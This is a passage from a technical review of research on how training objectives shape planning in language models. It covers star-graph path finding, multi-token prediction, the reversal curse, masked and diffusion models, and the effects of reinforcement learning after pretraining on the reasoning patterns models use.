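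Suppose a graph has five arms of four nodes each, all branching from the start node 7, and the correct path is 7 → 12 → 31 → 5 → 44. The prompt contains the pairs "31 5", "7 12", "5 44" and "12 31", scattered among sixteen pairs from the other arms. The model needs information from the far end of the arm to choose 12 over the start's four other neighbours. The easiest method is to work backwards from 44, since 5 leads to 44, 31 leads to 5, and 12 leads to 31.

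The later nodes need no planning. Under teacher forcing, the model sees the true node 12 when it predicts the next one, so it can look for the pair that begins with 12 and copy 31. The same lookup gives 5 and 44. A model that has learned the lookup but guesses among the five arms has an average loss of

(ln 5 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.609/4 = 0.402 nats

If the model initially gave 100 node numbers equal probability, its loss on each node was ln 100, or about 4.605 nats. Copying and guessing remove 91% of that loss without planning.

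A model that plans would remove the remaining loss, but training has trouble finding that solution. One wrong step in the backward search leads to an unrelated node, which makes the first prediction no better than a guess. If the network had to choose among ten operations at each of three steps, only one of the 1,000 combinations would lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under assumptions of this kind, the time needed to learn the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

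The researchers trained models on up to 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They used a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All three fitted the training graphs perfectly, but their accuracy on new graphs was about one divided by the number of arms, or 20% for five arms. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, even when it was the wrong one, which is direct evidence that they had learned the lookup.

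Even small models trained from scratch could solve the task when they wrote the path from end to start. The prompt determines the whole path, so a perfect model has zero loss in either order. Reversing the path only makes the solution easier to learn, because each step becomes a simple lookup with its own training signal.

On the star graph, the model gets the first node wrong four times in five, however short the path. This failure differs from the more familiar problem of errors accumulating as a model writes. That explanation assumes that the model has learned to predict each next token well but makes mistakes during generation, which checking and backtracking could repair. On the star graph, sampling several paths and checking where they end would still find the right arm, but by trial and error rather than by planning.

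### Solving the star graph with the ordinary loss

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the failure says little about next-token prediction in general. Small transformers trained from scratch did fail on the original task, even on graphs with nine nodes. But several modest changes let them learn it with teacher forcing still in place:

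- naming any node on the arm as the goal, instead of always the last one
- mixing graphs of different sizes
- hiding or replacing some of the earlier path nodes that the model sees during training
- training on a type of branching tree and testing on stars

The first two changes give the model easier versions of the same search. The model needs one backward step to find 12 if the goal is 31, and two if the goal is 5. Copying the later nodes still works in both cases, so the copying shortcut can't be the whole cause of the failure. Frydenlund concludes that the original task lacks intermediate problems from which a model could build up the full search.

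The order of the connections in the prompt also matters. The task became learnable when each arm's connections appeared in sequence, even when other arms' connections came between them. A left-to-right transformer can only pass information from earlier positions to later ones, so with shuffled connections it needs different rules for different orders. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the architecture.

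None of the methods scaled well to larger graphs, even though the largest settings had only five arms or 15 nodes per path. They were also fragile. Under conditions close to the original ones, varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs, which may explain why another team's attempt failed. These experiments refute the claim that next-token prediction cannot learn the task, but they don't show that it learns such searches easily.

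On this task, written intermediate steps helped reliably only when the training text demonstrated working backwards. Models trained on text that listed the arm in reverse before giving the path learned the task easily. When the models could first list the arm's nodes in any order, some runs succeeded, but the models did not discover that the backward order was easiest. When the text instead listed pairs of each arm's first and last nodes, only 4 of 80 runs succeeded, because the models still had to trace each arm to make the pairs.

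Next-token training on natural text can teach a model to look ahead to some extent. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes evidence that a single internal state of an ordinary language model can predict several later tokens with surprising accuracy. A writer's next word often depends on how the sentence will continue, so anticipating later words can lower the loss on the next one. The star graph is an extreme case because only one token depends on the plan.

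### Predicting several tokens at once

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried to remove the shortcut by changing the objective. They replaced the true path in the input with uninformative tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the prompt alone. On most graphs, the models couldn't fit even the training data. On some easier graphs, the models solved new cases and learned the later nodes first, as a model working backwards would.

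Multi-token prediction is a milder change. The model still reads the true text so far, but at each position several output layers, or heads, predict several future tokens. With k heads, the loss is

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ (1/k) · Σₘ ln pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where T is the number of positions, m runs from 1 to k, and pₘ is the probability from the head that looks m tokens ahead. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. After training, the model can discard the extra heads and write one token at a time as usual.

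In the example above, the second head must predict 31 when the model has seen only the start node. It can't look up 31 from 12, because 12 is not yet in the input. A model that guesses the arm now has a loss of 1.61 nats on each of the two predictions, so the choice of arm affects more of the training signal.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared next-token and multi-token prediction on the same data. On graphs with two arms, next-token models stayed at 50% accuracy however many examples they received. Models that predicted one extra token reached 100% after 500,000 examples.

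To test whether removing the shortcut explained this gain, the researchers created a tree in which the path branches at every intermediate node, so copying from the previous node no longer reveals the next one. On this tree, next-token models improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token models still did better in most settings, especially with little data or small networks. The advantage must therefore come partly from something other than blocking the shortcut.

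Results on other planning tasks varied. On Countdown, accuracy rose from 60.3% with next-token prediction to 64.9% when the model predicted seven tokens at once, while predicting two made almost no difference. On 3-SAT, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a set of logical conditions holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%, though predicting four tokens gave lower accuracy than predicting three.

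### How looking ahead teaches a backward step

Huang and colleagues also prove that the second head can lead a simplified two-layer transformer to trace a path backwards. For example, the connections might be 3 → 7, 6 → 0, 7 → 2 and 3 → 6, with 3 as the start and 0 as the end. The prompt lists the connections, then the end, then the start, so it reads 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3. The correct next node is 6.

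In the first stage, the second head's loss trains the first layer to fetch the token just before the current one. At the last position, this token is 0, the end node, which the second head must predict. In the second stage, the second layer learns to find the other 0 in the prompt, in the connection 6 → 0. The first layer has already fetched the 6 before that 0, so the model outputs 6.

With next-token prediction alone, the untrained second layer averages over all positions. The correct node appears somewhere among the connections but never just before the last position. The first updates therefore push the first layer away from the lookup it needs, even though the network can represent the same solution under both objectives.

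The proof depends on the order of the prompt, which puts the token that the second head must predict where the model can easily access it. It also fixes some parameters, trains the layers in separate stages and connects the second head directly to the first layer. A standard eight-layer network showed similar attention patterns on graphs with five arms, so the mechanism also occurs outside the simplified model. However, ordinary text rarely states the goal of a passage at a fixed position.

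### Costs in language models

DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used multi-token prediction in training, with one extra token. But the extra predictions can compete with the next-token prediction that the model relies on to generate text. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which multi-token prediction harmed models below roughly 3 billion parameters.

One alternative predicts the model's own later internal states instead of exact tokens. A small extra network reads the state at one position and predicts the state several positions later. Training adds the mismatch between the predicted and actual states to the next-token loss. The extra network adds at most 1% to the parameter count and is removed after training.

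The comparison of objectives used models with about 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows each method's best Countdown result on new target numbers and its average score on 22 general language tests with the default lookahead of four.

| Objective | Countdown | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 46.4% | 40.4 |
| LightMTP, one future state | 56.7% | 40.1 |
| Several tokens, simple heads | 58.9% | 39.9 |
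| Several tokens, larger heads | 58.1% | 39.3 |
| Several tokens, DeepSeek's design | 55.4% | 35.8 |

LightMTP gained about 10 points on Countdown, while its general score stayed within the variation between training runs. The method with simple heads gained even more on Countdown. Its general score was lower, though also within that variation, but its next-token predictions on held-out web text were slightly and consistently worse than LightMTP's. DeepSeek's design scored clearly lower on the general tests. The methods that predict several tokens trained on 12–21% more text than the others, so a lack of training doesn't explain their worse results.

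To see whether the Countdown gain reflected planning, Czinczoll and colleagues checked after each equation whether the remaining numbers could still reach the target. LightMTP models kept the target reachable more often than next-token models. The benefit was less clear on GSM8K school mathematics. Given five attempts per problem, the best LightMTP version solved 43.8% of problems and next-token models solved 42.0%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

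Training a model to predict more than one step ahead can also strengthen steps that lead toward the right destination but never occur in the data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a tiny model trained to predict two steps ahead on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. The model strengthened the move from A to D, which is in neither path, because C and D both lead to E and training on E affected both.

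In larger tests on random graphs, the researchers chose cases in which a legal move and an illegal one led towards the same later point. Next-token models gave 99.5% of the probability to legal moves, and models that predicted four tokens gave 98.5%. If each step independently carried the same risk of an illegal move, a route of ten sampled steps would stay legal 95% of the time with the next-token models and 86% with the four-token models.

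Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by training each predicted future state to match the state the model reaches after reading the true steps in between. On random graphs, this raised the legal share from 98.5% to 99.0%. They also trained models on routes through Manhattan's streets. Nearly all the generated routes were valid under every objective, so the extra risk of illegal moves did not lead to more invalid routes in Manhattan. When they forced occasional random turns, 69% of routes remained valid with next-token training, 72% with eight-token prediction and 73% with state matching added. These gains are small given the reported uncertainty of about 1.5 points in each figure.

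### Facts learned in one direction

A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023 and tested it with invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey through Time". A model could say what Barrington had directed but fail to name her when asked who directed the film. The problem lies in recalling facts from the model's parameters. Strong models can often reverse a fact given in the prompt, as Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*.

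The left-to-right objective helps explain the asymmetry. The sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" trains the model to predict Bob from Alice, but not Alice from Bob. In principle, the model could work out the reverse probability with Bayes' rule, but it doesn't do this automatically when the question starts from Bob.

Showing a model many facts in both directions does not necessarily help it reverse facts it has seen in only one. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained small models from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts, 19,800 of them shown in both directions and the other 200 only forwards. With next-token prediction, accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was near zero, even though the text contained thousands of examples of how each relation reverses.

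Chain of thought does not easily solve this problem either. To write the forward fact before answering, the model must already recall A, which is the answer it lacks. If the question narrowed the candidates enough, the model could check them one by one, but that requires a search rather than a single recall.

### Predicting hidden words

Masked language modelling hides some words in a sentence and trains the model to restore them from the words on both sides. When it hides "Alice" in "Alice's husband is Bob", the model must recover her name from Bob's. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared this objective with masked fine-tuning, which keeps a left-to-right model. The model first receives a copy of the sentence with some words hidden, then learns to predict the complete sentence. When the copy hides "Alice" but shows "Bob", this requires the reverse association, from Bob to Alice.

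| Facts in the test | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The figures are accuracy on reversed questions. Next-token models scored near zero on all three sets. When the researchers never hid the first name or object of each fact, accuracy fell to 0% in every case where masking had worked. Training must therefore require the model to produce A from B at some point, not just show it both sides of a sentence.

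The gap between the two masking methods is harder to interpret. On the last two sets, the researchers used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) for masked language modelling and Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) for masked fine-tuning. These models differ in architecture, size and earlier training as well as in the objective.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the models that were better at reversing facts probably store the two directions separately instead of using one general rule. Inside both kinds of model, the states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a classifier found no distinctive change from one to the other. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated shared rule remains possible.

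### Diffusion models and the role of architecture

Masked diffusion models extend the hidden-word objective to generating whole texts. During training, a random share of the tokens in each text is hidden, and the model learns to predict them. To generate text, the model starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several rounds, in any order.

Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer left-to-right and diffusion models on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. The left-to-right model reached nearly 100% accuracy in that order and 0% in reverse. The diffusion model reached 97–99% in the trained order and 34–56% in reverse, depending on sequence length.

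The objective doesn't fully explain this transfer. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to predict A when B is on its right, but the reversed question puts B on the left. Jeon and colleagues show that their one-layer model can store the association from B to A independently of position, while the attention mechanism determines how strongly the model uses it. Training in one order can therefore also improve predictions in the other.

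They tested this explanation by changing only how the network represents position. On sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 12% when the network learned a separate representation for each absolute position. It was 43% with rotary encoding, a common method based on relative position, and nearly 100% with ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to distance. Accuracy in the trained order was at least 98% with all three methods. The same data and objective can therefore produce very different reversal abilities in different architectures.

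The researchers found similar signs in LLaDA, a large diffusion language model. When they fine-tuned it on parent-child facts stated in one direction, the probability of the correct answer in the other direction rose steadily but stayed lower than in the trained direction. Their analysis doesn't explain how a model learns when reversal is valid. "Alice is Bob's parent" must become "Bob is Alice's child", but a model that simply associates the names could wrongly infer that Bob is Alice's parent.

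### Reordered and reworded text

Developers can also change the direction of prediction by reversing the text. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained from scratch on fully reversed text can learn as well as those trained on forward text. The loss therefore does not favor left-to-right order, and a model trained only on reversed text should have the opposite weakness. Adding reversed versions of facts can let a model recall them in both directions, but Coda-Forno and colleagues note that this may distort the statistics of ordinary language.

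In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved a model's ability to reverse facts without training it on reversed facts or changing the loss. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented marriages. The training data included forward facts such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", along with statements that seem to add no information: "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They then asked the model for the name of Bob's wife.

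Training on forward facts alone left accuracy at zero. Accuracy rose to about 50% with the added statements and six repetitions of each forward fact. Results were about the same on a similar set of parents and children. The wording mattered a great deal, because the model learned no reversals when "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the statement about Alice's husband.

Accuracy also depended on name length. It was near 100% when the names were numbers that fit into one token, but only 10% when they were three tokens long. The model also learned a competing shortcut of copying the name in the question, so it answered that Bob's wife is Bob. Ma and colleagues could not eliminate this shortcut.

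This is good evidence that the reversal curse can be avoided with the ordinary loss, but weaker evidence that a model can infer reversals from forward facts alone. The added statements never link Bob's name directly to Alice's, but they train the model to produce Alice's name after a phrase about her husband's wife. That fits the masking experiments, in which reversal worked only when A was sometimes the word to predict.

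## Reinforcement learning on models whose earlier training is known

Suppose a model starts working backwards after reinforcement learning. It may have learned the method during that training, or it may have learned it from the pretraining text and only begun to use it more often. Sampling the base model many times doesn't settle the question, because a method that appears once in 10,000 responses will probably not show up in 1,000. Researchers who know the pretraining text can search it for the method. If they also chose the text, they can remove examples of the method, pretrain a second model and repeat the reinforcement learning.

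Most reinforcement learning studies start from released models whose pretraining data are not public. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Echo Chamber* that this leads to spurious conclusions about the trained models. Many of these studies use Qwen models, which were trained partly on undisclosed synthetic mathematics and code.

### Competition between solution formats

Zhao and colleagues pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and code, plus up to three collections of solved problems. Each collection has its own format, so a program can identify which format a response follows. The table shows how a solution to a simple problem would look in each format. In the problem, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more.

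| Collection | Solved problems | Format |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function that repeats the question, calculates 18/2 + 20 and returns 29 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | A short program between special tags, then the answer in a sentence |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary sentences and equations |

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training questions, rewarding correct answers. Most runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each reward with a second network's estimate instead of a group average.

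A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass over the questions, when its accuracy also rose fastest. By the end of training, a majority vote over 64 responses was about 5% more accurate than before, but pass@64 had fallen slightly. The loss of variety could explain the fall, since a model that stops writing solutions in words can no longer solve problems it could solve only that way.

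With a KL penalty ten times stronger, the model still wrote some solutions in words. Its pass@1 was about the same, and its pass@64 stayed stable. If training could adjust each correct response separately, the optimum under a KL penalty would keep these responses in their original proportions. The near-total switch under the weaker penalty therefore suggests that training moved whole formats at once.

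Reinforcement learning sometimes made a less common format dominant. One model, pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, began reinforcement learning with 62% of its responses in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. The TinyGSM format became dominant within the first pass over the data. In most runs with models of this size, the format with the highest accuracy after pretraining became dominant.

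Doubling OpenMathInstruct1 from four copies to eight reversed the outcome. Before reinforcement learning, the mix of formats was similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1. It ended less accurate than the model trained on four copies, and its accuracy dropped further near the end of training. The same thing happened with GRPO, so the result probably isn't a fluke of one PPO run. The extra copies must have changed something that the formats' shares and accuracy don't capture, perhaps how easily training could strengthen each format. Zhao and colleagues call the result a failure mode but don't identify its cause.

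The same data and reward can also favour different reasoning patterns in models of different sizes. The model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on all three collections, converged on solutions in words, although at the start this was its rarest format and TinyGSM was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in words. If so, training may favour the format with the most room to improve rather than the one that starts out best.

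Reinforcement learning also improved the models' performance within a single format. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone became more accurate, and its responses followed the collection's conventions more closely, including the type of quotation mark. Training only on GSM8K questions also raised the accuracy of the larger model pretrained on all three collections from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, which has harder problems. GPT-4.5 classified more of the errors that disappeared as misread questions and faulty algebra or logic than as arithmetic slips.

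### Matching the method to the problem

A model shouldn't settle on one method when different problems call for different ones. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied this with arithmetic modulo 11. Eleven symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10, and the assignment changes with every problem, so the model can't rely on familiar sums.

Once the model has decoded the symbols, a problem might read: start with 7, add 3, add 10, multiply by 4. Forward reasoning gives

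7 + 3 = 10, then 10 + 10 = 20 = 9, then 9 × 4 = 36 = 3

The inverse problem states the same steps and the result, 3, and asks for the starting number. Backward reasoning undoes the steps in reverse order. Undoing a multiplication by 4 means multiplying by 3, because 4 × 3 = 12 = 1. This gives

3 × 3 = 9, then 9 − 10 = −1 = 10, then 10 − 3 = 7

Forward reasoning also works on the inverse problem, but less directly. The model carries an unknown x through the steps to reach 4x + 8 = 3, then solves the equation to get x = 7.

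The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solutions with two to five steps. They trained one version only on forward solutions, another only on backward ones, and a third on an even mixture. All three solved about 80% of new problems of the same length. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on problems of this length.

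| Solutions in fine-tuning | All problems, before | All problems, after | Finding the result, after | Finding the start, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

Models previously trained on only one method levelled off at about 60% and 50% accuracy. On the type of problem that didn't suit their method, they did hardly better than guessing, which is right about 9% of the time. The model trained on both methods learned to use forward reasoning to find results and backward reasoning to find starting numbers, mostly within the first 40 training steps.

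Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this selection of methods the main cause of the gain and better execution the second. Judging roughly from the single-method models' scores, a model that always chose the suitable method but executed it only as well as before reinforcement learning would score about 70%. A model that executed both methods as well as after training but chose between them at random would score about 55%. Neither change alone comes close to 95.7%, so the order of importance is less clear than they suggest.

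The results also depended on the problems used for reinforcement learning. When those problems had only two to five steps, the mixed model's accuracy on longer problems rose to just 60%, and the single-method models got slightly worse. When 75% or 90% of the problems asked for the result, forward reasoning rose to the same share of responses. A reasoning pattern can therefore become more common after reinforcement learning simply because the training problems suit it.

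The researchers saw no new reasoning pattern emerge. The single-method models failed nearly all the problems that needed the other method, so learning it would have increased their reward. But the experiment controls only the fine-tuning data. Qwen's pretraining data probably included backward reasoning, and 20 passes over solutions of one kind may have suppressed it. Reinforcement learning lasted at most 1,000 steps, and a longer run might have produced a different result.

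In a further test, models had to solve several small problems in a row and use each answer in the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if fine-tuning had included chains of two. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that, on another artificial task, examples of combined skills also made later reinforcement learning more effective, but 100 examples were too few for one of the starting models.

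### How much early exposure is enough

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* measures how much earlier training is needed for reinforcement learning to work. Its models have 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. The number of arithmetic operations determines each problem's difficulty, and a response counts as correct only if the answer and every required step are right.

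In one experiment, the pretraining text contained problems about zoo animals that took 2 to 20 operations and problems about schools that took only two. The researchers varied the share of school problems, then applied the same reinforcement learning to every model, using problems of all lengths about both subjects.

The models learned to solve longer school problems, even those with 20 operations, when school problems made up 1% of pretraining, but not when they made up 0% or 0.1%. They had already trained on long chains of operations in the zoo problems, so they may only have needed enough school examples to connect the new subject to these chains.

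The 1% threshold is specific to this setup. In another test, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but covered all lengths. The model improved substantially on school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. The amount of exposure needed therefore depends on what the examples contain.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the difficulty of the training problems. For models pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems in this range but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 even on problems with 15 to 20, where the base model had scored close to zero. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations achieved little because hardly any responses earned a reward.

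The researchers also divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest problems, the combination did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone. Using most of the computation for mid-training gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using most of it for reinforcement learning worked better on longer ones. With larger amounts of computation, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training may therefore do more to save computation than to raise the limit of what a model can eventually learn.

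### Predicting later gains in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of pretraining instead of its content. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human chess games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, giving a reward only if every move in the solution was correct.

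Across 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, the researchers described puzzle accuracy R after reinforcement learning with computation C as

R = R₀ + B · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

where R₀ is the accuracy at a fixed reference amount C₀, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in computation. If B were 0.05, ten times as much reinforcement learning would add five percentage points.

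Pretraining loss closely predicted R₀. Their rank correlation was −0.99 at the highest reference amount, so models that predicted human moves better almost always solved more puzzles later. The gain B rose with the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84). When the researchers held out each run in turn and predicted its result from its pretraining loss and the other runs, the typical error was about one percentage point. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern across 14 lengths of pretraining.

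The straight-line formula describes only the range tested, and it must eventually fail because accuracy can't exceed 100%. All the chess models also learned from the same kind of games, and a low loss might predict later gains less well if the pretraining text lacked a method that the puzzles required. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that targeted pretraining data matter more for reinforcement learning than model size does.

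In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) found that fine-tuning data also affect whether a chess model's reasoning agrees with its moves. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model in different ways before reinforcement learning. Training it to name the best move directly led to the strongest play, but its later reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Training it on sequences of several moves led to similarly strong play, and its reasoning matched its moves.

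### Rare moves that become likely

Because chess has a limited number of legal moves, Shen and colleagues could measure how reinforcement learning changed the probability of each one. They used a model with 50 million parameters and averaged over 128 samples of its reasoning per puzzle. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often moved correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three.

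One common account, that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model's existing preferences, can't explain why a rare move overtakes common ones. Sharpening raises every probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1, which never changes the order of the moves. If a correct move has a probability of 4% and a wrong one 40%, sharpening with α = 2 makes the wrong move 100 times as likely as the correct one, up from 10 times. Shen and colleagues found that the model's preferences did sharpen on average, but by very different amounts from puzzle to puzzle.

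A move with a probability of 4% still turns up often enough in groups of eight responses for a reward to strengthen it. But the puzzles in this analysis were not used for reinforcement learning, so the model must have learned something from other puzzles that helped it recognise good moves in new positions.

Training also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles, which may be why pass@16 barely changed in the larger models while pass@1 rose. In their written reasoning, the models considered more and better alternatives after training, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

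### Shortcuts absent from the training text

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create a method is in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026). They pretrained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters using fixed rules. For example, "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a". The model saw only one rule applied at a time, so it learned to reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a", but never saw "bae" become "a" in a single step.

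Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the correct single letter. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve harder problems the usual way. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts by combining several rules into one valid step. It reused many of these shortcuts across problems.

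The calculation for a single problem implies that a reward can't strengthen a solution the model never produces. But 60% of the training problems were short enough for the ordinary route. The model could earn rewards and practise shortcuts on these, then use the shortcuts on longer strings. So a pattern absent from a model's attempts at hard problems may still become common if the model can first learn it on easier ones.

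The shortcuts still depended on pretraining. They appeared earlier and more often when the pretraining text contained longer runs of reductions. A control model pretrained on text with just as many reductions, but fewer in a row, did not reliably develop shortcuts. What a model learns from its training text therefore depends on the order of the steps as well as how often each one occurs.

The training objective also mattered. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own successful responses. Fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, and many of the shortcuts it produced were invalid. An invalid step can appear in a response that happens to end with the right letter. Suppose four of eight responses succeed, and an invalid step occurs in one of the successes and three of the failures. A quarter of the fine-tuning examples then contain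 the step. GRPO also learns from the failures, where the step is more common, so it lowers the step's probability. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that repeated fine-tuning on correct responses did worse than PPO and shifted the model much less towards one format.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, this time on simplifying logical circuits. Reinforcement learning again produced valid shortcuts, including one that neither fine-tuning nor the training problems had required. Arbitrary symbols hid the meaning of the logical operations, but Qwen had probably seen similar simplifications in pretraining, so the experiment with letters is better evidence that the shortcuts were new.

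### What counts as new

These studies seem to disagree about whether reinforcement learning selects, refines or creates reasoning patterns. Part of the disagreement comes from differing standards for what counts as a new pattern.

| Study | Main effect of reinforcement learning | What would count as new |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Selects one format, then refines it | A format from outside the pretraining text |
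| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Matches methods to problems and refines them | A method absent from fine-tuning |
| *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* | Extends known operations to longer problems | Success on problems the base model fails in 128 attempts |
| Shen and colleagues | Strengthens likely moves and some rare ones | A correct move that had been very unlikely |
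| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Combines known rules into shortcuts | A valid step that is not one of the original rules |

Whether a result counts as new depends on which of these standards is used. A chess move with a probability of 4% has a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts, so it would not count as new by the standard of the word-problem study. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat combining skills as a form of refinement, so they might also call the letter shortcuts refinement. Zhao and colleagues could hardly have detected a new format, because their program classified every response without recognisable code as ordinary text.

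The tasks also differ in whether the model needs a new method. In *Echo Chamber*, a model can solve a school mathematics problem with any of the formats, so it only needs to choose the best one and use it well. In the letter task, the token limit rules out the ordinary method on hard problems, so the model can earn the reward only by using a shortcut. Model size may also matter. In chess, pass@16 rose sharply at the start of reinforcement learning for a model with 20 million parameters but stayed nearly flat for larger ones. None of the models in these experiments had more than 7 billion parameters.

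Two findings still conflict after allowing for different definitions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that models needed examples of chained problems before reinforcement learning could improve chaining, while Abdulsalam and colleagues' model combined rules without having seen any combined steps. Problem difficulty could explain the difference. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started reinforcement learning with chains of three to five problems, which may have been too hard to earn many rewards, while the letter task included problems the model could already solve. Adding chains of two problems to the reinforcement learning, but not to the fine-tuning, would test this explanation.

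## Released models compared before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers usually study reinforcement learning on hard competition problems by comparing a released base model with a version of it trained on rewards. The comparison shows what the rewards changed, but not which training text gave the base model its abilities.

### Base models catch up after many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a test with many physics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model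 solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

In one run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others, as well as on MATH-500.

| Training steps | New olympiad problems, pass@1 | New olympiad problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
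| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. Over those steps, pass@256 barely changed, and it rose slightly on MATH-500. Coverage fell mostly after that.

In another comparison using the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the original solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a sample of programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained version 20, including one that the original had not solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models can already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that reinforcement learning makes it quicker to find. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

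Their most direct evidence about reasoning paths is perplexity. On two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's responses perplexities as low as those of its own most typical responses. But perplexity averages over all tokens and can hide a few improbable choices. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 990 tokens in a response and 0.01 to each of the other ten. The perplexity is 1.16, compared with 1.11 if all 1,000 tokens had probability 0.9. But the base model's chance of making all ten improbable choices is 1 in 10²⁰.

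### Lucky guesses and longer training

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A high pass@1024 on the AIME is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the problems, unless somebody also checks the reasoning.

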